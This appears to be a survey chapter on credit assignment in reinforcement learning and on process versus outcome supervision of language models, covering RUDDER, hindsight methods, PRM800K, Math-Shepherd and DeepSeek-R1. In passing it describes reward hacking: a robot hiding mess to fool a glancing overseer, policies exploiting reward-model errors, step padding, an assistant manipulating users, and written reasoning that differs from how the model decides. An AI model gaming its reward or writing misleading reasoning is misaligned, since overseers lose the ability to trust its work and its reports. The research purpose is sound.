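The term "scalable oversight" later came to include cases where people cannot evaluate the work correctly even with plenty of time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) outlined a general research programme based on learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training an agent on it. For tasks too difficult for the user to judge alone, it proposed training other agents in the same way to help with the evaluation. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of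 the skills a task requires. In their experiments, people who could consult an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. This result is encouraging, but the researchers could measure the improvement because they knew the correct answers, which nobody has in the cases that motivate the wider definition.

Infrequent scoring and inaccurate scoring need different remedies. If an overseer is accurate but scores only 10% of episodes, more scores or a better reward model will reduce the noise. If the overseer approves every proof with a certain subtle error, scoring 100% of episodes instead of 10% rewards the error ten times as often. A reward model trained on the overseer's approvals would also learn to reward the error in unscored episodes.

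## 2018 to 2023: dividing a final return among the steps that earned it

Even when the score for a whole episode is correct, the agent must still work out which of its actions earned it. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) designed a task called Key-to-Door to study this problem in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*. A simulated agent starts in a room where picking up a key earns nothing by itself. It then spends 30 seconds in a second room, collecting apples for points. In a third room, it can open a locked door for a further reward if it picked up the key.

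At 15 steps per second, the apples separate the key from the door by 450 steps. With a discount factor of 0.96, a reward that far away keeps about a hundred-millionth of its value, so the agent has practically no reason to pick up the key. With a discount factor of 0.998, the reward keeps about 41%, but the agent's returns then also include most of the apple points, which vary from episode to episode. Hung and colleagues calculated how much this noise hurts a method such as REINFORCE. If $\Delta\theta$ is the update after an episode and there is no discounting, the ratio of signal to noise is approximately

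$$\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta]\|^2}{C\cdot\text{Var}(\text{apple points}) + \text{Var}(\Delta\theta\text{ without apples})},$$

where $C$ does not depend on the rewards. Once the apples dominate, doubling their variance halves the ratio, and the agent has to average over twice as many episodes to make up for it. In the experiments, agents without discounting learned to take the key when the apple points varied little, and did worse as the variance rose.

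Temporal-difference learning avoids most of this noise, but its one-step form is slow over long delays. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates it needs to correct a wrong estimate can grow exponentially with the delay. In the row of ten states the growth was only linear, because the reward's effect moved back one state per episode. Even at that rate, the effect would take about 450 episodes to move back 450 steps.

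### RUDDER: rewarding changes in a prediction

RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", turns credit assignment into a prediction problem. Its main component is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps an internal memory of what it has read. The network trains on finished episodes, learning to predict the final return after every step. If $\hat{g}_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the agent's new reward for that step is the change in the prediction:

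$$r'_t = \hat{g}_t - \hat{g}_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{g}_0 = 0$$

Suppose that opening the door is worth 1, and leave the apple points out. A very short episode might look like this:

| Step | Action | Predicted return | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enters the first room | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Walks around | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | Picks up the key | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Collects apples | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | Opens the door | 1.0 | 0.2 |

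The new rewards add up to 1, the same as the original return, but most of the reward now comes as soon as the agent picks up the key. The first 0.2 reflects the average episode's return, since the predictions start from zero. The last 0.2 is there because agents with the key sometimes fail to reach the door. If this agent had failed, the last step would have received −0.8, but picking up the key would still have earned 0.6, whereas a Monte Carlo method would have given it no credit.

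The network's last prediction may differ from the true return. If the network predicts 1.0 and the return is 0.9, RUDDER adds a correction of −0.1 at the end.

This is easier than learning a value function, even though a value function also predicts the return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tried to use an LSTM as a value function and failed, because returns are hard to predict at the start of an episode. Much less is uncertain near the end, so the network learns to predict well there first, and the errors in these late predictions train it to store the early events that matter. It can therefore identify a key event well before its predictions at the start of an episode are accurate enough to serve as a value function.

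The network could also predict the return without identifying the step that earned it. If the screen shows whether the agent has the key, the last screen is enough to predict the return, and the network need not learn to detect when the agent picked the key up. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the network the differences between consecutive states. The key then appears in the input only when the agent takes it, so the network has to store that event to predict the return, and the event receives the credit.

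### When redistribution preserves the best policy

Moving a reward to an earlier step doesn't change which policy is best if the new rewards add up to the original return in every episode. Every policy then has the same expected return as before. The final correction makes the sums match even when the network predicts badly.

This argument requires a discount factor of 1. Suppose two plans both earn 1 at step 10, and the network moves the first plan's reward to step 1 but leaves the second plan's at step 10. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first plan is now worth 1 and the second 0.39, although they were equally good.

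Potential-based shaping leaves the delayed reward in place, whereas RUDDER replaces it. The ideal redistribution leaves no expected reward for later, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that this happens when the expected new reward for each step equals the change in the action value of the original task:

$$\mathbb{E}[r'_t] = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The agent can then compare the actions in a state by averaging the immediate reward for each, and the length of the episode no longer matters.

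An ideal redistribution is ideal only for the policy it was calculated for, so the network has to keep learning as the agent improves. Arjona-Medina and colleagues did not prove that the whole process ends at the best policy, and they expect a proof to be difficult because learning may settle on a different one.

### Bombs, grids and Atari games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed several small tasks around the weaknesses of older methods. In one, a bomb explodes at the end of the episode. The agent can try to defuse it, which succeeds half the time and earns a large reward at the end, or it can earn small immediate rewards by running away. In another, called Trace-Back, moving up and then right costs 50 immediately but earns 150 at the end. Any other start earns 50 immediately, and what the agent does after the first two moves makes no difference. These are the average numbers of episodes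 that each method needed on Trace-Back to reach 90% of the best return:

| Method | Delay of 6 steps | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER (two versions) | 727–996 | 906–1,186 | 1,049–1,159 |
| Look-back advice, best version | 4,036 | 10,982 | 35,852 |
| Potential-based shaping, best version | 11,397 | 37,033 | 170,455 |
| Q-learning with eligibility traces | 14,720 | 44,017 | 186,874 |

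Look-back advice is a variant of shaping whose potential depends on actions as well as states. In these figures, the time for Q-learning grows roughly with the square of the delay, while RUDDER's time barely grows. This is a very large advantage, but not the exponential one that Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe.

The results on 52 Atari games are more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO with and without RUDDER, with three training runs per game. RUDDER had the higher average score over the whole of training in 32 games and the higher final score in 29. Coin tosses could easily have produced a split of 29 to 23. The case for RUDDER depends on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected because their rewards come late:

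| Game | Final score with PPO | Final score with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

In Bowling, the points come at the end of a turn that lasts more than 200 frames, and RUDDER moved them to the actions that steered the ball. In Seaquest, it rewarded the submarine for surfacing to refill its oxygen. But RUDDER more than halved the final score in Hero, where its network produced spurious rewards, and lowered the score in Gopher from 102,916 to 23,367. The network processed games in pieces of about 500 frames to save computing time, so these results are only weak evidence of how RUDDER handles longer delays.

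As a safeguard, the Atari version also mixed the advantages from the original and new rewards according to how well the network had predicted the return. Returns were scaled to lie between −10 and 10, and the new rewards got half the weight when the prediction error was 1 and none when it was 2 or more.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reversed the usual question. Instead of predicting what will follow from an action, they estimated how likely the action was, given what followed. Let $h_k(a|s,s_k)$ be the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it was in state $s_k$ after $k$ more steps. By Bayes' rule,

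$$\frac{h_k(a|s,s_k)}{\pi(a|s)} = \frac{P(\text{reach } s_k \mid s, a)}{P(\text{reach } s_k \mid s)}$$

The ratio is above 1 if the action made the later state more likely, below 1 if it made it less likely, and exactly 1 if it made no difference. Harutyunyan and colleagues showed that the advantage of an action is

$$A^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) - r^\pi(s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k\left(\frac{h_k(a|s,s_k)}{\pi(a|s)} - 1\right) r_k\right],$$

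where $r^\pi(s)$ is the policy's average immediate reward in state $s$.

Suppose the agent picks up the key in 10% of episodes and opens the door, for a reward of 1, in exactly those episodes. The probability that it took the key, given that it opened the door, is 1, so the ratio is $1/0.1 = 10$ and the reward gets a weight of $10 - 1 = 9$. Because the door opens in 10% of episodes, the advantage without discounting is $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$. This equals the difference between the return of 1 in episodes with the key and the average return of 0.1.

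If the apples' room looks the same with or without the key, seeing the agent collect an apple gives no clue about whether it took the key, so the ratio is 1 and the apples get a weight of 0. But if the screen shows a key in the agent's inventory, every apple state reveals the early choice. The ratio is then 10 in episodes with the key and 0 in the others. The formula is still right on average, but the noise from the apples returns in full.

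The expectation covers all episodes that start from $s$, whichever action the agent took first, so one episode can update the estimates for every action. This helped in a task where the agent could walk along a chain of states or jump straight to the goal. When the policy rarely jumped, ordinary estimates of the jump's advantage were poor because they used few examples, while the hindsight estimates stayed accurate.

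A second version uses the return $Z$ in place of a later state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a|s)}{h_z(a|s,Z)}\right) Z\right]$$

Here $h_z(a|s,Z)$ is the probability of the action given the return, and the average covers episodes that begin with $a$. This version needs no value function, and it works even when later states look alike. But if unrelated rewards make the return noisy, the network has to model that noise. In a test where the first choice decided the final reward and random rewards came in between, this version did no better than an ordinary policy gradient. The version that uses later states was the most robust to the noise.

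All these tests used tiny environments, and Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger ones to future work. The main obstacle is that the hindsight probability usually has to be estimated, as *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out. Small errors can have a large effect because the formula divides by the policy's own probability. If an irrelevant action has a probability of 1% and the network's hindsight estimate is 3%, an unrelated reward gets a weight of 2 instead of 0. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) was still addressing the instability of the ratio. Some recent methods for language-model agents also judge actions in hindsight.

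### Temporal value transport

Hung and colleagues used the agent's memory to solve their own task. Their agent stores a compressed record of every step. When it predicts the value of its current situation, it can search these records and give each one an attention weight based on how well it matches the search. In front of the door, the agent learns to look up whether it took the key, because this helps it predict the reward.

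Temporal value transport treats a strong search of this kind as a sign that the remembered moment mattered. If the agent searches its memory at step $t'$ and the strength of the search exceeds a threshold, the algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of each earlier step $t$:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, \hat{V}_{t'+1}$$

The attention weight on step $t$ is $w_{t'}[t]$, the predicted value just after the search is $\hat{V}_{t'+1}$, and $\alpha$ is a discount applied once per jump, regardless of the jump's length. With a predicted value of 8, an attention weight of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.9$, the step where the agent took the key gets a bonus of 3.6. Those within $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps of the search get no bonus, because ordinary learning already handles them.

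In Key-to-Door, only the agent with value transport reliably learned to take the key. In a harder task, the agent had to search two rooms for a coloured square, collect apples for 30 seconds, and then pick the matching colour from four. The apple points had a standard deviation of about 25. Again, only the agent with value transport succeeded, and it learned faster with these apple rewards than the other agents did with apples worth nothing. It also solved a version with two periods of apple collecting, in which it needed a key to reach the square.

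Unlike RUDDER, value transport adds reward without taking any away, so it may change which policy is best. Arjona-Medina and colleagues raised this objection, and Harutyunyan and colleagues also called the method biased. Hung and colleagues describe it as a heuristic and acknowledge that an agent can search its memory even when no distant action mattered. On ordinary tasks without long delays, an agent with value transport generally did about as well as the same agent without it, and slightly worse on one task.

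### Fitting rewards that add up to the score

A simpler approach looks for a reward for each state and action such that the rewards in an episode add up to its return. With $R(\tau)$ for the return of an episode $\tau$ with $T$ steps, the network $\hat{R}_\theta$ learns by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\left(R(\tau) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat{R}_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

This requires running the network on every step of an episode to use a single score, which takes a lot of computation for long episodes. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a random sample of $K$ steps and multiplies the sum of their predicted rewards by $T/K$, where $T$ is the number of steps in the episode. With 100 steps and a sample of 10, the method adds up ten predicted rewards and multiplies the sum by ten.

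The estimated sum is right on average, but sampling pushes training toward spreading the reward evenly across steps. Suppose the return of a 100-step episode is 1. If each step gets a reward of 0.01, every sample gives the correct total. If a single decisive step gets the whole 1, a sample of 10 steps includes it only 10% of the time, and the estimate is 10 in those cases and 0 in the others. The estimate then has a variance of 9, which counts as error in training. With a sample of 50, the variance falls to 1. With a sample of 1, the method becomes uniform redistribution, an earlier technique that gives each action the average return of the episodes in which it occurred.

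Ren and colleagues consider this preference useful because many different rewards can fit a small number of scores, and the smoother ones are easier to learn from. They report substantial improvements over other methods on simulated robots that received one reward per episode. The score in such tasks does build up gradually, as with the distance a robot runs.

In Key-to-Door, a reward of 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else fits every score perfectly, and the delay between picking up the key and receiving the reward is as long as before. Return decomposition of this kind can recover individual rewards from a total reported late, but it does not necessarily find the early action that made a later reward possible. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) also describes an extension that assigns rewards to intervals of time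 instead of single steps.

### How much can one score per episode teach?

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020), analysed the same additive model. They assumed that the score is the sum of unknown rewards for each state and action, plus noise. Each episode then provides one equation. If a robot gets 1.3 for cleaning two kitchens and a hall, and 0.8 for one kitchen and a hall, then a kitchen must be worth 0.5 and a hall 0.3. For an agent that already knows how the environment responds to its actions, they proved that regret after $N$ episodes is at most of order

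$$SAH\sqrt{N},$$

up to logarithms, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. Regret also grows with $\sqrt{N}$ when the agent sees every reward, so scoring only whole episodes makes learning slower but does not change this rate.

An overseer may find it easier to call an episode good or bad than to give it a number. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied this case. They assumed that the probability of a good label is

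$$P(\text{good}\mid\tau) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\phi(\tau)}},$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is a known list of $d$ features of the episode and $w$ is an unknown list of weights. The best action may now depend on everything that happened earlier in the episode. An agent that has almost certainly earned a good label should play safe, while one that is far behind should gamble.

Their algorithm's regret also grows with $\sqrt{N}$, but the other factors are enormous, including $d^{3.5}\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ measures how uninformative the labels can be. $\kappa$ is 4 if every episode has an even chance of a good label, and about 100 if some have only a 1% chance. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a separate feature for each combination, $d$ is 800. The bound then guarantees nothing until about $10^{21}$ episodes have passed, ignoring constant factors. The algorithm may also take impractically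 long to compute its policy, because it must consider policies that depend on the whole past. A second version is efficient if the features also add up over steps and the agent can explore all of them, but its regret grows somewhat faster.

These results show that learning from one label per episode is possible in principle, but not how many labels a real system would need.

### Correlation, luck and games

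A network that predicts returns learns what tends to come before a high score, which may not be what caused it. Suppose a cleaning robot used to turn on a lamp mainly on evenings when the staff had left early, and those evenings got high scores because there was less mess. If the network's prediction does not already account for the early departures, it might rise from 0.5 to 0.8 when the lamp goes on. On a busy evening, the robot then gets 0.3 for the lamp and a correction of −0.3 at the end. These cancel out if the robot learns from the sum of its rewards, but if it uses only the immediate reward, it learns to turn on the lamp every evening. Using only the immediate reward is the main source of RUDDER's speed.

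Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that spurious rewards can disturb learning. Hindsight credit assignment can also assign spurious credit if the input to its network omits something that influenced both the action and the outcome. The surest check would be to repeat the episode from the same point with a different action, which is possible in a simulator but usually not in real office work.

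All these methods also need some successes to learn from. PPO with RUDDER and PPO alone both scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never earns a point. Hung and colleagues' agent learned about the key only because it sometimes picked it up by accident. To learn more from rare successes, RUDDER stores surprising episodes and replays them often to its network. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also suggest starting from recordings of human experts.

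In *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised January 2026), Li, Huang and Sun also try to learn from unrewarded steps. If its confidence is high enough, their network assigns an unrewarded step one of the nonzero rewards the agent has already seen. The network trains on rewarded steps in the usual way. For the others, it learns to make the same prediction from a slightly altered copy of the observation as from a heavily altered one.

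On Montezuma's Revenge, Li and colleagues' method reached nearly twice the best score of an earlier method that learned from rewarded steps, but the scores were low. In a separate test with three runs, the best score averaged 167 with a standard deviation of 104, and a run's best score can come from a single lucky game. On Seaquest, the method reached 477, while PPO without redistribution had reached 1,616 in RUDDER's experiments, though with 200 times as much training. Li and colleagues also do not require the estimated rewards to add up to the true return, so an agent could collect these rewards repeatedly without finishing the task, like the cyclist who rode in circles.

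Nearly all of this evidence comes from games and simulated robots, where the final score is correct and easy to compute. An overseer's score may take much more effort to produce and still be wrong. If an overseer glances in from the doorway and gives a high score to a room with the mess hidden under the rug, RUDDER's predicted score will rise when the robot lifts the rug to hide the mess, and the robot will get most of its reward for that step.

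## 2022 onward: scoring a language model's answer or its steps

RUDDER and similar methods infer which steps contributed to a final score. A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its steps, so an overseer can read and score each one directly. Process supervision rewards the model for each step, whereas outcome supervision rewards it only for the final result.

Take a problem with two steps. Notebooks cost 3 dollars each, and Ana buys four of them with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? A model might write any of these solutions:

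| Solution | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 8 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 4 × 3 = 14, then 20 − 14 = 8 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 7 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

The middle solution overstates the cost by 2 dollars and then the change by 2 dollars, so the errors cancel and the final answer is right. Outcome supervision makes both errors more likely. It also discourages the correct multiplication in the last solution because a later step is wrong. Such misplaced credit tends to average out over many problems, since 4 × 3 = 14 usually leads to a wrong answer, but the learner needs more examples as a result.

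### The first comparison

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. One model learned to imitate complete worked solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because people supplied every step. Another was given five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained on those that reached the right answer, repeating this over several rounds.

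In the test, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. For each model, people then checked the steps in 200 solutions that had the right final answer.

| Supervision of the model | How the solution was picked | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
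| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The model trained only on final answers got almost as many problems right, with a few tokens of supervision per problem instead of hundreds, but its correct answers more often rested on faulty steps. The size of that difference is uncertain because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The figure of 19.8% would be 7.9% if a step counted as wrong only when both checkers said so, and 31.7% if one was enough. Some of the faults are muddled sentences rather than bad arithmetic. In the paper's example, a model correctly works out that a man needs 12 face masks for two days, but writes along the way that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

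To train the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that was false or had to be undone before the solution could succeed. Every earlier step counted as correct, and the mistake and every later step counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The outcome reward model also made a prediction after every step, but its label for each step was whether the final answer was correct.

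The outcome reward model was trained without step labels, yet it agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found recognizing a sound step easier than working out the answer and comparing. When they trained a policy on this model's scores instead of on final answers, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers. In other domains, bad steps may often lead to outcomes that score well, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction.

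### 800,000 step labels

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). The problems came from MATH, a collection of maths problems at the level of school competitions. People labelled each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. A neutral step might be technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

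Lightman and colleagues mostly collected labels for solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model, since the model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label as useful as about 2.6 ordinary ones.

The process reward model $\hat{p}$ estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution with $K$ steps gets the product as its score:

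$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \hat{p}_i$$

A solution with eight steps, each with a probability of 0.95, scores about 0.66. If one step's probability drops to 0.2, the score drops to 0.14. To test a reward model, Lightman and colleagues had a fixed language model write many solutions to each problem, used the reward model to select one, and checked its final answer. The process reward model selected a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat majority voting and the outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions available. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it selected a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

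This comparison was not clean because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, with labels from their large process model instead of people. Step labels worked better than final-answer labels at every quantity of data. They also worked better than a single label from the large model for the whole solution, which, unlike a final-answer check, could mark a solution wrong for its steps even if the answer was right. Locating the mistake therefore helped even after accounting for errors that cancelled out.

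### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final accuracy between process and outcome supervision, while Lightman and colleagues found a large one. The two experiments are most alike when a reward model chooses among finished solutions. In that setting, Uesato and colleagues got 14.1% wrong answers with their process model and 14.8% with their outcome model. But the process model had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, while the outcome model learned from 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, or about 683,000. Lightman and colleagues' curves also show that a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that the advantage of process supervision appears when the two have similar amounts of data.

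Problem difficulty probably also affects how much it helps to score individual steps. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that another one failed tells us little. When a problem is easy and has few steps, there are fewer places where the error could be.

The 2023 result from Lightman and colleagues concerns choosing among solutions written by a language model. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train that model, so they did not test whether step rewards make a better policy.

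### Step labels from final answers

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a calculation. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and had another model, the completer, finish the solution $N$ times. If $a_j$ is the answer of the $j$th completion and $a^*$ the known right answer, the soft label is the share of completions that succeed:

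$$y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) gives an example in which a model has to compute $3x$, then $2y$, then their sum, for $x = 51290$ and $y = 90718$. The model gets $3x$ wrong by 100 and $2y$ right, so its total is also wrong by 100. To label the first step, the method keeps only the wrong value of $3x$, has the completer finish the problem ten times, and counts how many totals are correct. If every completion uses the wrong value, the label is 0. The correct value of $2y$ then also gets 0, because it comes after the mistake.

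These labels are a form of outcome feedback, since the answer key is their only outside information. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and no discounting, the soft label is a Monte Carlo estimate of the completer's value function at that step. The method uses extra computation to repeat the rest of the solution from a chosen point, which shows how much the earlier part mattered. This check is easy for a written solution but rarely possible in real office work. *BioPRM* (2026) cites another method that derives step rewards from outcome labels without any completions, by giving the reward model a particular form.

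Such a label therefore measures whether the completer can still succeed, not whether the step is true. If the completer recovers from the false step 4 × 3 = 14 in 10% of attempts, the step gets a hard label of 1 about 34% of the time with four attempts and about 57% with eight. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they checked 160 steps by hand. Their hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more. A completer that is better at noticing and repairing errors would cause false steps to be labeled 1 even more often.

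The labels were nevertheless good enough to train on. Wang and colleagues used PPO to train Mistral-7B, a small language model, on either step rewards or a single reward from an outcome model:

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Step rewards did about two percentage points better than outcome rewards. After this training, however, using the same process reward model to choose among the improved policy's solutions to MATH problems gave 41.1% accuracy, against 42.3% for a simple majority vote. Wang and colleagues think the reward model was no longer good enough to judge the improved policy. In another test, a small reward model judging a much larger model's solutions also did worse than majority voting. This is discouraging for oversight, where the overseer may well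 be weaker than the model it oversees.

### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for right answers

By 2025, the leading approach to training models to reason no longer scored individual steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained R1-Zero without human demonstrations or a learned reward model. Rule-based checks compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones and ran its programs against test cases. The model earned rewards for passing these checks and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

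For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. If answer $i$ gets the reward $r_i$, its advantage under GRPO, the training method, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 answers are right, and the format reward is ignored, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens in any false steps on the way to a right answer. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

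R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to reconsider its own steps without having been shown how. One reason such crude credit assignment worked so well is that the rule scored about 5.3 million answers, 512 in each of 10,400 updates, while PRM800K covers 75,000 solutions. Another is the starting model, since DeepSeek had tried the same training on smaller models, which failed to improve and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

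Several DeepSeek researchers had worked on process rewards in *Math-Shepherd*. DeepSeek gave three objections to using these rewards in large-scale training. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because labels from models may be poor and labels from people do not scale. Third, once a learned reward model supplies the reward, the policy exploits its errors, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in training. It published no figures for its attempts and said they do not show that the approach cannot work.

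The last objection applies to any learned reward model, whether it scores steps or whole answers, and DeepSeek used neither kind for reasoning tasks. It still needed learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no rule can check the answer. In one stage of training R1, the released model, DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

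Training the model on answers left its reasoning hard to read, with English and Chinese mixed in the same passage. For R1, DeepSeek added a very simple process reward, based on the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance, which shows that what people want from the reasoning can conflict, at least a little, with getting the most answers right.

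### The safety argument for supervising process

A year before PRM800K, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for process supervision on other grounds in *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), an essay published by their research organization, Ought. Their main claims were that process supervision can train systems for tasks whose outcomes take too long to observe, such as forecasts several decades ahead, and that it leaves no outcome measure for a system to game.

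People already trust a lot of work before they see its result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, although nobody had seen an identical one unfold. A reader can assess whether iron supplements help without taking them and waiting, by checking that each study was a randomized trial, that its participants were similar enough, and that its methods had no glaring flaw.

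Uesato and colleagues note that an assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction may push users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the reward for each action depends only on a person's judgement of that action, a later change in the user's preferences does not increase it, so training does not favour actions because they lead to that change. The assistant might still cause such a change by accident. A later proposal, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), builds a training method on this idea of approval that does not depend on outcomes. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* traces the idea mainly to Paul Christiano.

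The argument depends on where the step labels come from. A person who sees a cleaning robot lift the rug and sweep dirt under it can object on the spot. *Math-Shepherd*-style labels would instead measure how often the episode ends with a good score from that point on. If the final score comes from a glance through the doorway, these labels would reward lifting the rug, just as RUDDER would. Automatic step labels therefore have the precision of process supervision but not its safety benefit, because they come from the same outcome measure that the robot can game.

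### What it costs to check steps

Human labels avoid that problem but need people who understand the work. Even for grade-school arithmetic, Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their data because annotators disagreed or the problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues accepted only labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of screening questions. Uesato and colleagues point out that measuring the power use and area of a computer chip's layout is simple, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. Ought proposes breaking long tasks into short ones that people can judge separately. It is still unclear whether most valuable work can be divided this way, and a plan can fail as a whole even if a reviewer approves every part.

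A learned model of those human judgements can also be gamed. Suppose that the reward is the sum of the step scores, and that the model gives 0.9 to useful steps and obviously true statements alike. Three useful steps then total 2.7, while twenty trivial ones total 18. Similar padding appeared even without training on the scores. In an early phase of labelling for PRM800K, solutions grew one approved step at a time and often got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did to rank solutions, removes the gain from padding but does not help when the model gives a false step a high score.

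The written steps also may not be the computation that produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues note that most of a language model's reasoning may happen inside the network, and that this matters most where a model might deceive. A model that remembers the answer to Ana's problem can write two correct sums before it and earn full marks for reasoning it did not use. Step scores therefore give direct control over what the model writes but only indirect control over how it decides. This is less of a problem for an agent that acts in the world, because sweeping dirt under a rug is itself a step, whatever the agent writes about it. It is more serious for an overseer who relies on written reasoning to discover the agent's intentions.

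Stuhlmüller and Byun also conceded that there are strong incentives to train on outcomes. Training a whole system on a single measure can almost always improve that measure, and in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had replaced more structured ones. Lightman and colleagues had hoped process supervision would avoid a trade-off between safety and accuracy, because it was both safer and more accurate in their experiments. But DeepSeek's results favored outcome rewards for training policies on problems with checkable answers.

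### Where step scores help and fail

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports a later comparison by Zheng and colleagues, in which existing process reward models typically failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. A general language model asked to criticize each step did better, so the result is evidence against the specialized reward models rather than against checking steps.

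Using the scores as rewards is riskier than using them to choose among answers, because over many updates a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) says that process reward models improve credit assignment and speed up learning, but warns against relying on them as the main reward. It cites work in which policies raised their step scores without reasoning any better.

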